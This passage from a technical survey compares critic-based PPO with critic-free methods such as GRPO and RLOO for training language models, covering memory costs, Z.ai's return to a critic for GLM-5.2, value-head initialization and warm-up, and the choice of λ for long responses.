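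The estimates differ because a model in training takes up far more memory than a frozen one. A common setup with the Adam optimizer needs about 16 bytes per parameter for a model in training: two for the weights, two for the gradients, and 12 for a high-precision copy of the weights and Adam's two running averages. A frozen model needs only the first two. At 7 billion parameters, that makes 112 GB for the policy, 112 GB for the critic, and 14 GB each for the reference and reward models:

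$$112 + 112 + 14 + 14 = 252 \text{ GB with the critic}, \qquad 112 + 14 + 14 = 140 \text{ GB without}.$$

Removing the critic saves 44 per cent of memory before counting activations, or half if the recipe has no frozen models, as in many reasoning runs. The switch to automatic checks therefore increased the critic's share of memory, since the critic became the only large model besides the policy.

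In exchange for the saving, GRPO needs more samples per prompt. *What Broke & Why* treats this as a minor drawback because developers were already sampling several attempts per prompt. That is reasonable for a mathematics problem that takes a minute to answer, but less so for a software task on which one attempt can run for hours. This difference matters in the GLM-5.2 case below.

The critic is also hard to train because it has to be accurate at every token, while the reward model usually scores only the last one, as DeepSeek's team pointed out when it introduced GRPO. Suppose a 5,000-token solution contains a false start but reaches the correct answer. With λ = 1 and no KL penalty, the critic's target is 1 at every token, including those in the false start. The critic can learn that a false start is bad only from many rollouts that contain similar ones and mostly fail. A group baseline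 requires estimating only the average reward for each prompt, and 8 or 16 samples are enough for a usable estimate.

The difficulty of training a critic doesn't determine how useful a good one would be. A group baseline gives every token in a response the same credit, which avoids the hard problem of predicting value at each token but loses the information those predictions would provide. With VAPO, ByteDance tried to overcome the difficulty by training the critic better.

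The remaining complaint, and the hardest to measure, is tuning. Using a critic means choosing its starting weights, learning rate and number of updates per batch, as well as λ. A mistake in any of these affects the policy through the advantages, so a developer may see the policy failing and have to trace the problem to the critic. Group-based methods also have settings to tune, such as the number of responses per prompt and the mix of easy and hard prompts, but they have no critic that can fail to learn.

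### The case against PPO in *Back to Basics*

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024), from the language-model developer Cohere and its research lab, makes the most complete argument that RLHF never needed PPO's machinery. According to the paper, PPO has a critic and clipping because it was designed for tasks like controlling a simulated robot, where the policy starts out random, gradient estimates are noisy, and one bad update can ruin the policy. In RLHF, the language model is already competent after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and it puts most of its probability on a few continuations.

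In a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the team found that the most probable token received about 60 per cent of the probability at each step after the first, and the top 16 together received more than 90 per cent. With so few realistic choices, the team expected gradients to be steady enough without PPO's protections.

Two experiments on PPO support the expectation. Ahmadian and colleagues trained the Llama model on a dialogue dataset with λ set to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward rose with every increase in λ, so λ = 1, which relies least on the critic's intermediate predictions, did best. They then switched off clipping for both the policy and the critic, and learning hardly changed. Clipping had affected less than 5 per cent of the loss on average, even though they took two gradient steps per batch. Removing the probability ratio as well gave,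 if anything, a slight improvement.

Their further step is to stop treating each token as a separate decision. The reward model scores only the finished response, and the next state follows with certainty from the token just chosen, because the new text is simply the old text plus that token. The whole response can therefore count as one action. With $\tilde R$ for the reward-model score minus the KL cost of the full response, the gradient estimate becomes

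$$\big(\tilde R(x,y) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad b = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \tilde R(x^s, y^s),$$

where the baseline $b$ is the average reward over the $S$ training steps so far. This is REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline. It needs no critic and only one response per prompt. RLOO's baseline adapts to the difficulty of each prompt but takes more sampling time.

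The main experiment compared six methods on two tasks. One was TL;DR, the Reddit summarization dataset that Huang and colleagues also used. The other was Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. The policies were Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters on both tasks and Llama with 7 billion on dialogue. Besides PPO, REINFORCE and RLOO, the team tested DPO and RAFT, a form of rejection sampling that repeatedly fine-tunes on the best of $k$ fresh responses. It also tested "vanilla policy gradient", which keeps PPO's critic as a baseline but sets λ to 1 and removes the ratio and the clipping. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with reference answers on 1,000 test prompts. The figures are the percentages of comparisons won:

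| Method | Trains a critic | Fresh responses per prompt | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 1 | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Yes | 1 | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE, moving average | No | 1 | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO | No | 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO | No | 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RAFT | No | 2 | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
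| RAFT | No | 4 | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| DPO | No | 0 | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RLOO with four responses beat PPO by 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1 points. These results are stronger evidence against λ below 1 and for per-prompt baselines than against having a critic, though readers have often taken such gaps as evidence against critics. Vanilla policy gradient, in the second row of the table, still trains a critic, yet it recovers 2.8, 7.2 and 20.3 points of the gap. Replacing its critic with a moving average and treating the response as one action adds only 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points. With 1,000 prompts, the sampling error on each win rate is about 1.5 points, so the two smaller differences could be chance. The rest of RLOO's lead comes from having several responses to the same prompt.

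PPO's result on the Llama dialogue task is also suspiciously poor. It looks more like a failed run than the best PPO can do, because the policy's answers shrank to an average of 16.5 tokens, compared with 39.1 for vanilla policy gradient, 60.6 for RLOO with four responses and 104.4 for DPO. GPT-4 judged which answer was more helpful, and a reply of a dozen words will usually lose that comparison.

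The search for settings was also narrow. Ahmadian and colleagues tried learning rates of 0.000001 and 0.00001 for PPO, vanilla policy gradient, RLOO and RAFT, and also tried 0.00002 for the last two. They chose 0.000001 for every method, so the extra option gave RLOO no direct advantage. But Huang and colleagues used 0.000003, which lies between the two values tried for PPO, and got a win rate of nearly 80 per cent on the same dataset with a Pythia model of the same size. The judges differed, so the two win rates are not directly comparable, but the result gives some reason to think that PPO could have improved on 67.6 per cent.

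The comparison between RLOO and RAFT is relevant to Meta's choice of rejection sampling. Averaged over the three settings, RLOO won 61.3 per cent of comparisons with two responses per prompt and 61.9 with four, while RAFT won 56.1 and 59.5. RLOO with two responses therefore did slightly better than RAFT with four. RAFT discards all but the top response, and it performs worse when the ranking is unreliable. Adding random noise to the reward scores hurt it considerably more than RLOO. A developer with a noisy reward model therefore has some reason to prefer a method that also learns from lower-ranked responses. However, Meta's recipe differs from RAFT in many ways, and neither Llama model was part of the experiment.

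Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check GPT-4's choices against human preferences or study over-optimization, in which the reward-model score keeps rising while real quality falls. They also limit their claim about whole responses to settings where the reward comes at the end. Agents differ from their setting in another way: after an agent runs a command, the computer produces the next text, so the agent's own tokens no longer determine the next state. Whole-rollout rewards still give a valid gradient for agents, but the argument that the gradient will be steady is weaker because part of the outcome depends on what the environment returns.

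### Z.ai's return to a critic

Z.ai switched from GRPO to PPO to train GLM-5.2 for agentic tasks. Its announcement, *GLM-5.2* (June 17, 2026), presents the model as one for long tasks, with a context window of a million tokens. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai trained earlier GLM models with GRPO. GLM-5.2's tasks ran so long that the team divided each attempt into pieces, which made it hard to average across attempts. With PPO, a critic could judge each attempt individually.

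Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) give a fuller technical explanation in *CompactionRL*. They are researchers at Tsinghua University, and three of them worked on the method as interns at Z.ai. They state that Z.ai used it to train GLM-5.2. In *compaction*, an agent that has nearly filled its context window writes a summary of its work so far and continues from the summary and its last few turns. This splits an attempt at a task into a chain of segments, at points that differ between attempts. In their experiments, compaction began when fewer than 10,240 tokens of context remained, with at most three compactions per attempt.

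The policy writes the summaries, so Li and colleagues train it on them too, and the only reward is whether the whole task succeeds. The quality of the summaries affects the results. When they kept the working agent fixed and changed only the model that wrote the summaries, the share of software problems solved ranged from 49.0 to 55.5 per cent.

The first problem with group comparison here is delay. Z.ai's training is asynchronous, meaning the policy keeps updating while other machines are still producing rollouts. If seven attempts at a task finish in ten minutes and the eighth compacts its context three times and takes two hours, GRPO cannot compute any of the eight advantages until the last attempt ends. By then the policy has changed, and the seven finished attempts are out of date. With a critic, each attempt can enter training as soon as it finishes, and one attempt per task is enough.

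The other difficulty is assigning credit after compaction. Each attempt continues from its own summary, so two attempts at the same task may be in very different positions. Suppose the critic predicts a 60 per cent chance of success before a summary and 20 per cent after it, because the summary left out the path of an important file. If the agent recovers and succeeds, then with λ = 1 the tokens just before the summary get an advantage of $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$ and those just after it get $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$, so the harder part of the work gets more credit. GRPO would give every token in the attempt the same advantage. The critic provides this benefit only if its prediction falls after a bad summary, and critics became unpopular because they were unreliable at this kind of prediction.

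Compacted attempts can still be compared as a group, because each ends with one reward, and those rewards have a mean and a standard deviation. Li and colleagues cite two earlier methods, SUPO and Memex(RL), that used GRPO to train agents to manage their context. They object that such methods ignore the differences between segments and have to wait for the slowest attempt.

Compaction also makes trouble for the critic. Computing GAE separately within each segment places the final reward at the end of every segment, so the outcome looks much closer to early actions than it was. Li and colleagues multiply each advantage by a factor that depends on how many trained tokens come later in the attempt:

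$$\hat A_{s,i} = (\gamma\lambda)^{N_{>s}}\, A^{\mathrm{loc}}_{s,i}.$$

Here $A^{\mathrm{loc}}_{s,i}$ is the advantage of token $i$ computed within segment $s$, and $N_{>s}$ is the number of trained tokens in all later segments. With γ = 1, λ = 0.9999 and 10,000 later tokens, the factor is about 0.37. They call this an approximation and chose it because exact GAE across segments would prevent them from processing the segments in parallel.

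The experiments show that the method works, but not that it needed a critic. A 106-billion-parameter GLM model solved 66.4 per cent of a sample of 200 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults. That was 6.6 points more than the same model scored with compaction before this training. A 30-billion-parameter model gained 5.5 points to reach 56.0 per cent. The main comparisons are with the models before this training, PPO without compaction, and a version that does not train on the summaries. None of these isolates the effect of using a critic instead of a group baseline.

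Hou and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *CompactionRL*, do compare the two in their paper on single-rollout asynchronous optimization (SAO). Like *CompactionRL*, their paper states that Z.ai used its method to train GLM-5.2. Both methods use a critic and one rollout per prompt, but *CompactionRL* updates the policy with PPO's clipped objective, while SAO discards every token whose probability ratio leaves a set range. The papers therefore agree that GLM-5.2's agent training used a critic, but they don't establish which update rule it used. Describing the final model's training as "PPO" is accurate in the broad sense of critic-based training.

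Z.ai seems to have kept the approach, though the evidence comes from secondary accounts. *GLM 5.3*, a post by Baseten, which hosts the model, says the successor's training included SAO with compaction, and the research firm SemiAnalysis lists the same technique for both models. *Li2SAO* (2026) points out that SAO relies on a pretrained critic that its developers have not released, so outsiders cannot fully reproduce the recipe.

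One developer's switch on one kind of task is modest evidence for using critics in general. Only four months earlier, GLM-5's reasoning stage used groups of 32 responses. Compared with that kind of task, mathematics problems have shorter attempts, less variation in running time and no compaction, so the reasons for the switch mostly do not apply to them.

### PPO in the open-source libraries

Developers can still use PPO without writing it from scratch, but support varies among the main libraries. Hugging Face's TRL has GRPO and RLOO trainers in its main package, but in late 2025 its maintainers moved the PPO trainer to an experimental section, where code can change or disappear between releases. Users of verl and OpenRLHF, two libraries built for larger runs, can choose how to compute advantages with a setting whose options include GAE with a critic, GRPO and RLOO.

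Z.ai's own library, slime, also supports critic-based training, and Li and colleagues used it for their PPO runs. *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, the company's public repository for these models, describes slime as the GLM team's reinforcement learning framework and also refers users to ms-swift, which supports both PPO and GRPO. Libraries that support PPO may implement it differently, since each chooses its own details, such as the critic's starting weights and the default λ.

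## Initializing the value head

PPO uses the critic's predictions from the first batch, before the critic has learned anything from the policy's rollouts, so a developer has to decide what those first predictions should be. The critic's body is usually copied from an existing language model, but the value head is a new layer with no weights to copy. The exception is a critic copied from a reward model, which already has a layer that outputs one number.

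### Starting at zero

According to Hugging Face's 2023 catalogue, OpenAI's 2019 RLHF code initialized the value head's weights and bias to zero. The reward model's final layer, though very similar, started with small random weights, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d+1}$ for a network whose hidden state has $d$ dimensions. The difference makes sense because the reward model is trained before anyone relies on its scores, while the value head's first outputs are used to compute the policy's advantages.

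If every prediction is zero, $\delta_t$ in GAE is just the reward $r_t$, and with no discounting the advantage becomes

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l\, r_{t+l}.$$

When the value head initially outputs zero, each token's advantage at λ = 1 is the total reward from that token onward, so the first update is a policy gradient without a baseline. At λ = 0.95, the final score has a weight of about 0.31 in the first token's advantage for a 24-token response, the length used in OpenAI's style tasks. OpenAI's code also whitened the advantages, which subtracts their mean and so provides a crude baseline before the critic has learned one.

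Random weights would have added noise. If the numbers in the internal state are around 1 in size, a value head initialized randomly, as the reward model's head was, produces predictions with a standard deviation of about 1. OpenAI had also scaled its reward scores to a standard deviation of 1, so the critic's meaningless initial predictions would have varied about as much as the scores.

A zero start doesn't stop the critic from learning. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *S3AC*, a critic-based recipe for long mathematical and scientific reasoning, write out the gradients for a head with weights $w$ and internal state $h_t$. With the prediction $v_t = w^\top h_t$, the final reward $R$, the error $e_t = v_t - R$ and a loss of half the squared error, they are

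$$\nabla_w = e_t h_t, \qquad \nabla_{h_t} = e_t w.$$

When $w$ is zero, the head still gets a gradient and is updated at the first step, but the rest of the network gets no gradient until after that update.

Shen and colleagues also retested the old choice by training the critic of a 35-billion-parameter model from four different starts. The policy stayed out of the experiment, so the figures show only how well the critic predicted the final reward:

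| Standard deviation of the head's starting weights | Value loss, first 20 steps | Value loss, last 20 of 342 steps | Steps that hit the gradient limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 2.0% |
| 0.00005 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 1.8% |
| 0.0005 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 26.3% |

The rewards are 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, so a critic that always predicts zero has a loss of 0.5. The critic with the largest starting weights did worse than that for the first 20 steps, though it had nearly caught up by the end. The size of the starting weights matters a good deal if the policy uses the critic immediately, but very little if the critic trains first. Shen and colleagues prefer 0.0005, but they list no repeated runs for this comparison, and a difference of 0.01 in the final loss doesn't justify switching from zero initialization.

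*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still advises initializing the value head at or near zero, because large initial predictions produce huge advantages. But one of the two settings it suggests has a scale of $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.022 for the model in the table ($d = 2{,}048$). That is more than twice the scale that did worst.

A new head can also disturb the rest of the critic. Shen and colleagues found that the head's 2,048 weights accounted for over 99 per cent of the gradient's squared norm in the first 10 updates. Gradient clipping scales down the whole gradient when its norm exceeds a limit, so a large gradient in the head also shrinks the updates to every other layer. They raised the critic's limit from 1 to 10, which cut the share of clipped steps from 99.7 to 12.5 per cent. The final value loss was 0.20 with either limit and with no clipping, so the case for a higher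 limit rests on this reasoning rather than on the measured loss.

### Copying the reward model

OpenAI's 2020 summarization project started the critic as a copy of the reward model, and InstructGPT did the same. The critic predicts the reward model's score, and a copy already contains what the reward model has learned about good and bad responses. Hugging Face's 2024 catalogue follows this practice on the grounds that it improves the first gradients that reach the policy and reduces the policy's drift during training. Both claims come from earlier work, and the catalogue includes no run with a different initialization. Zheng and colleagues found that a critic copied from the supervised model gave similar results to one copied from the reward model. Pretraining the critic, as in PPO-max, gives either copy time to adjust.

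A copied reward model gives the right value at the last token but not necessarily at earlier ones, because its training loss uses only the score at the end of the response. The 2024 catalogue prints the token-by-token scores for one summary, which ends with "leave me alone?". The score is −4.63 after "leave", −3.93 after "me", −1.83 after "alone", 0.24 after the question mark and 0.65 at the end marker. The Hugging Face team found that almost all scores before the end marker were negative, for every policy and every reward model.

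In a critic, the same numbers serve as predictions of the final reward. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so the KL costs are zero and $\delta$ is simply the rise in the score:

| Token | Prediction before it | Prediction or reward after it | $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "me" | −4.63 | −3.93 | 0.70 |
| "alone" | −3.93 | −1.83 | 2.10 |
| "?" | −1.83 | 0.24 | 2.07 |
| End marker | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.41 |

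Each of these tokens gets credit largely because it makes the text look more finished. At λ = 1, the advantage of "me" is $0.65 - (-4.63) = 5.28$, which is far too high, but the error only adds noise because a wrong baseline doesn't change the average update. At a lower λ, the early tokens of a long response get their advantages mostly from such rises in value, so the error biases the update. A 53-token summary is short enough to limit this bias.

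### The collapse on long reasoning

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteDance's use of the standard RLHF settings on long mathematical reasoning. The researchers started from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that they had fine-tuned on a few dozen examples to write out its thinking before its answer. A program gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for an incorrect one. They used no KL penalty and set λ to 0.95. The test problems came from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students.

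As soon as training began, the model's responses became much shorter and its accuracy fell. The checker graded only the final answer, so it was unlikely to favor short responses. Yuan and colleagues therefore examined the advantages and found that they were systematically higher for tokens near the beginning of a response. They attribute this to initializing the critic from the reward model, which gives lower scores to less complete responses. The critic's predictions start too low and rise as the response gets longer, and GAE adds up these increases as if they were improvements.

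They mostly assert the last step, that high early advantages lead to shorter responses. Making early tokens more likely doesn't by itself make a response end sooner. The summary example suggests a more direct explanation. If the critic's prediction rises as the text nears completion, tokens that complete it sooner get credit.

Their remedy is *value pretraining*, also known as critic warm-up:

1. Hold the policy fixed, for instance at the supervised model, and keep sampling responses from it.
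2. Train the critic on these responses with λ = 1, so that its target at every token is the reward the response actually received.
3. Continue until the value loss is low and the critic accounts for much of the variation in rewards.
4. Save the critic and load it at the start of each reinforcement learning run.

With a fixed policy and λ = 1, the targets do not change during warm-up, so training the value head is ordinary supervised regression. Yuan and colleagues saw the value loss fall quickly at first and then slowly. They interpret the fast phase as the critic's outputs reaching the right range and the slow phase as the critic learning which tokens make success more likely, so a brief warm-up may only get the outputs into the right range.

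They call the full recipe VC-PPO. It combines value pretraining with separate settings of λ for the policy and the critic. With a context length of 8,000 tokens, they report these scores, in per cent:

| Method | AIME | GPQA (graduate-level science) | Codeforces (programming contests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 | 38.7 | 7.3 |
| VC-PPO without separate λ | 29.4 | 46.9 | 9.9 |
| VC-PPO | 41.9 | 48.6 | 11.4 |
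| GRPO | 35.8 | not given | not given |

With 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO reached 48.8 per cent on AIME and GRPO 38.9, while the two were about level on GPQA and Codeforces.

The rise in AIME score from 5.6 to 29.4, which the table seems to attribute to value pretraining alone, may also reflect a change in λ. The AIME and GPQA scores in the second row are identical to those of another run in which the policy and the critic both used λ = 1, whereas plain PPO used 0.95. The table also has no run with separate λ settings and no pretraining, despite the claim in the text that removing either component hurts.

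A different experiment isolates the effect of pretraining better. Yuan and colleagues trained the critic for 50, 100 or 150 steps before starting the policy, then compared the policies after 100 steps of policy training. The AIME scores were 20.6, 30.1 and 25.1 per cent, respectively. They attribute the decline after 100 critic steps to overfitting, but AIME has only 30 problems a year and they report no repeated runs, so the results don't reliably show that 100 steps is optimal. The gain from 50 to 100 steps is larger than the later decline, and GPQA also rose, from 43.9 to 48.5. The best evidence for value pretraining may be that response length no longer collapsed after it.

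Initializing the critic from a reward model can work even when a program checks the answers. Tülu 3 compared starting points for the critic on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and got better results from a general reward model than from a language model without reward-model training. Solutions to these problems usually take a few hundred tokens at most, so the final reward is close to the first token and the critic has less to unlearn. This result is compatible with the earlier failure if the copied model's low early scores do harm only in long responses.

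### Pretraining the critic and freezing it

A critic that can learn most of its task in advance may not need to train alongside the policy at all. *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (Huang, Wang et al., 2025) tests this idea in preference-based RLHF with Decoupled Value Policy Optimization (DVPO). Developers collect human preferences before PPO and add none during it, so the paper argues that training a reward model and then a critic to predict its scores adds no information, and that one can train a value model directly on the preference data. DVPO trains this model once, freezes it, and uses its estimate for each token as that token's advantage. The value model also receives sample questions and answers from the policy, so that it can account for how that policy tends to respond.

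The team trained the value model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of scored responses, and compared DVPO with PPO on four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct, DVPO scored 39.2 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts, and PPO scored 36.3. Starting from Mistral 7B Instruct, DVPO scored 24.7 and PPO 19.4. The scores were almost the same, 11.8 for DVPO and 11.7 for PPO, on the 8-billion-parameter base model that the team had fine-tuned themselves. DVPO used 30 to 40 per cent less memory and 30 to 45 per cent less time than PPO. Its frozen value model was also more accurate on held-out responses than PPO's critic at the end of training, with 68.1 per cent accuracy against 60.6 per cent for Llama.

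The theory behind freezing is weaker than these results. Unlike the reward for a finished answer, the value of a partial answer depends on the policy that will complete it. A promising start to a proof has a higher value under a policy that is more likely to finish the proof. The team's equivalence proof assumes that the value model stays close to the true values of the current policy, and freezing puts that assumption at risk. They acknowledge that the method may fail when the policy changes a lot.

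Training for reasoning changes the policy a great deal. In Shen and colleagues' 35-billion-parameter model, the share of responses longer than 24,000 tokens that were correct rose from 5.0 per cent at the start to 61.8 per cent after 1,600 training steps. A critic frozen at the start would have kept predicting that very long responses nearly always fail, even after most of them were correct.

### What recent critics start from

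Many reasoning and agent runs have no reward model to copy. Their developers usually start the critic from a language model with a new value head and train it before the policy relies on it:

| Recipe | Starting point of the critic | Training before the main run |
|---|---|---|
| *Le Critique* | Copy of the base policy with a random value head | 20 steps |
| *T1* | Second copy of the policy's architecture with a value head | One pass over 14,601 terminal tasks, then two rollout steps |
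| *S3AC*, 35 billion parameters | Language model with a near-zero value head | Two passes over 327,680 responses |
| *Bringing Value Models Back* | Language model that writes out its estimate | Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning |

*Le Critique* (2026) uses 20 pretraining steps, which it describes as a deliberately simple choice, and cites earlier work that gained from longer pretraining. *EasyPPO* (2026) uses 30 steps on each of its three tasks. These counts are not comparable across recipes because a step can cover a few hundred responses or many thousands. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), the critic generates written reasoning followed by a number, so there is no value head to initialize. This takes about 2.1 times as much computation per iteration as standard PPO.

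The measured benefit of warm-up ranges from large to small. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model that learns when to use a search tool scored about 9 points lower on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, when its critic was not warmed up. The policy and critic share most of their weights, so a random value head sends bad gradients into the policy. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) varies the warm-up of a value head from 0 to 30 steps on three agent benchmarks. The best setting, 10 steps, beat no warm-up by only 1.1 to 1.5 points, and 30 steps did slightly worse than 10.

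*EVPO* (2026) helps explain what warm-up does. On two puzzle games, one set of runs trained the critic alone for 200 steps before the policy started. In another, both started together, but for the first 25 or 50 steps the advantages used the batch's average reward instead of the critic's predictions. Both versions improved on plain PPO. The second doesn't train the critic in advance, so using its predictions too early must cause much of the harm. Ignoring a new critic for a few dozen steps also takes less compute than generating a separate set of responses to pretrain it.

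Developers who pretrain the critic have to choose which policies' responses to train it on. Yuan and colleagues sampled from one fixed policy, which leaves the critic with few examples of long, correct responses. Shen and colleagues pooled responses from policies of different strengths, from several stages of earlier experiments. Early in the main run, their critic predicted rewards better than one trained only on the initial policy's responses. After 1,600 steps, the policy trained with their critic averaged 80.8 over seven benchmarks, compared with 79.9 with the other critic. The pooled dataset also contained five times as many responses, so the gain may come from quantity rather than variety. The 0.9-point difference is also small, and the gap between the two critics narrowed as both kept learning.

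### Signs of a bad start

Three measurements from the first steps of a run can reveal a badly initialized critic. *Explained variance* is the share of the variation in returns that the critic's predictions account for:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big[\hat{G}_t - V(s_t)\big]}{\operatorname{Var}\big[\hat{G}_t\big]}.$$

A perfect critic has an explained variance of 1, and one that always predicts the same number, such as a value head initialized to zero, has an explained variance of 0. A negative value means that subtracting the critic's predictions adds noise to the advantages. *T1* reports an explained variance of −33.6 at the start of a run without critic pretraining, so the critic's errors varied about 35 times as much as the returns it was meant to predict. The value stayed negative for 30 of the 58 logged steps. In a run with a pretrained critic, it never went below zero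 and settled between 0.71 and 0.86. That run also had different tasks and a more detailed reward, so pretraining may not account for the whole difference.

Explained variance does not detect constant errors. A critic whose predictions are all 5 too low gets a perfect score of 1, because its error never varies. The value loss includes this error, but it has to be compared with a baseline. With rewards of 1 and −1 and a loss of half the squared error, a critic that always predicts the average reward has a loss of $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of tokens that belong to correct responses. If $p$ is 0.5, this baseline is 0.5, and a loss of 0.18 is good. If $p$ is 0.1, the baseline is 0.18, so a critic with the same loss is no better than one that always predicts the average reward.

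Good figures on both measures don't guarantee that the policy will improve. In smaller trial runs for *T1*, using a 27-billion-parameter model, raising the critic's learning rate increased explained variance from −39 to 0.11, but the reward stayed flat. The team concluded that the training data was the problem.

Response length is the easiest of the three to track, and it was the visible symptom in ByteDance's failed PPO run. A policy can also shorten its responses for good reasons, such as dropping repetition, but then accuracy should not fall. If length and accuracy fall together in the first steps, the next thing to plot is the average advantage at each token position. If it declines steadily from the start of the response to the end, that suggests the critic's starting weights are the cause.

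## Training the critic on long responses

A critic that starts well still has to keep learning as the policy changes. On long responses, λ caused more trouble than any other inherited setting. Later teams kept the values of 0.9 and 0.95 from early RLHF projects, even in runs where a response could be thousands of tokens long.

### Why λ = 0.95 stopped working

Take a response of $T$ tokens with no discounting, no KL penalty and a single reward $R$ at the end. The reward's weight in the first token's advantage is $\lambda^{T-1}$. For the 24-token continuations in OpenAI's 2019 style tasks and for a 1,000-token solution to a mathematics problem, the weights at λ = 0.95 are

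$$0.95^{23} \approx 0.31, \qquad 0.95^{999} \approx 6 \times 10^{-23}.$$

The weight on the final reward halves about every 13.5 tokens back from the end of the response. Only the last 45 tokens receive that reward with a weight of at least 0.1, however long the response is.

A tiny weight would do no harm if the critic were exact. Each $\delta$ would then be the true change in expected reward from one more token, and leaving out the later terms would only remove noise. But under the standard setup the critic learns with the same λ. Writing out its target from the GAE formula gives

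$$\hat G_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{l-1}\,V_{\mathrm{old}}(s_{t+l}) + \lambda^{T-t}R.$$

At the start of a 1,000-token response, the second term is close to zero, so the target is an average of the critic's own predictions, mostly for the next few dozen tokens. Information about the outcome therefore moves backward by roughly 20 tokens per round of training. A critic that stored a separate number for each position would need about 50 rounds before the outcome affected its first prediction. A neural network may need fewer because it generalizes across positions, but errors in its initial predictions also carry over into the targets. This helps explain why training on long reasoning suffered so much when the critic was copied from a reward model and gave low scores to early tokens.

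### Higher and length-dependent values of λ

The simplest remedy is to set λ to 1 for both the policy and the critic, though this makes the advantages noisier. If a response has an even chance of success for most of its length, each token in that stretch gets an advantage of 0.5 or −0.5, even if it made no difference to the outcome. Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open project from 2025, trained reasoning models this way with otherwise plain PPO.

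Yuan and colleagues introduced *decoupled GAE* alongside value pretraining. It uses λ = 1 for the critic's targets, so the critic learns from real outcomes, and λ = 0.95 for the policy's advantages, which makes them less noisy. For the early tokens of a long response, those advantages still come almost entirely from the critic.

Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept the separate λ for the critic and made the policy's λ depend on the response length $L$. The weights in GAE, $1, \lambda, \lambda^2, \dots$, sum to about $1/(1-\lambda)$, which roughly measures how many tokens ahead an advantage looks. At λ = 0.95 the sum is 20. The ByteDance team set it to a fixed fraction α of the length:

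$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda} = \alpha L \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}.$$

The first token of a response gives the final reward the smallest weight, which is now

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{\alpha L}\right)^{L-1} \approx e^{-1/\alpha},$$

nearly the same for every long response. The table compares this minimum weight across settings. Teams have used all three values of α.

| Setting | 24 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
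|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.95 | 0.31 | 6 × 10⁻²³ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁷⁹ |
| λ = 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.00004 | 10⁻³⁵ |
| Length-adaptive, α = 0.05 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Length-adaptive, α = 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Length-adaptive, α = 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| λ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

VAPO uses α = 0.05, so its early tokens still get almost nothing directly from the final reward, even though the team argued against λ = 0.95 because the weight falls to about 0.006 after 100 tokens. The formula mainly extends the horizon of the advantage estimate, from 20 tokens to 400 in an 8,000-token response. VAPO still relies on the critic for most of the response, and its success suggests that a critic trained on real outcomes is reliable enough for this. The formula suits only long responses, because with this α any response shorter than 400 tokens gets a λ below 0.95.

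The team trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model without supervised fine-tuning and measured accuracy over 32 attempts at each problem from AIME 2024. VAPO reached 60 per cent, and three repeated runs all peaked between 60 and 61. DAPO, a critic-free descendant of GRPO, had scored 50 with the same base model. The team then removed VAPO's seven changes to PPO one at a time:

| Version | AIME 2024 score |
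|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without value pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without decoupled GAE | 33 |
| VAPO without length-adaptive λ | 45 |
| VAPO without the higher upper clipping limit | 46 |
| VAPO without equal weight for every token in the loss | 53 |
| VAPO without an extra imitation loss on correct responses | 54 |
| VAPO without repeated sampling of each prompt | 55 |
| VAPO | 60 |

Each of the seven drops in score measures how much one part matters when the other six are in place. The drops add up to 123 points, but VAPO beats plain PPO by only 55, so they are not shares of the gain. By this measure, the three changes to the critic and its λ matter most. However, VAPO's lead over DAPO doesn't all come from the critic, since the imitation loss adds about six points and would work without a critic.

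The ablations compare length-adaptive λ only with a lower λ, not with λ = 1. Gong, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared it with λ = 1 in *Segmental Advantage Estimation*, using an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, pretrained critics, α = 0.2 and responses of up to 8,192 tokens. Averaged over four mathematics benchmarks, the adaptive version scored 38.89 and λ = 1 scored 38.76. The adaptive version was 3.5 points ahead on one benchmark and 3.8 behind on another. On this evidence, moving away from 0.95 matters a great deal, but the adaptive formula adds little over using λ = 1.

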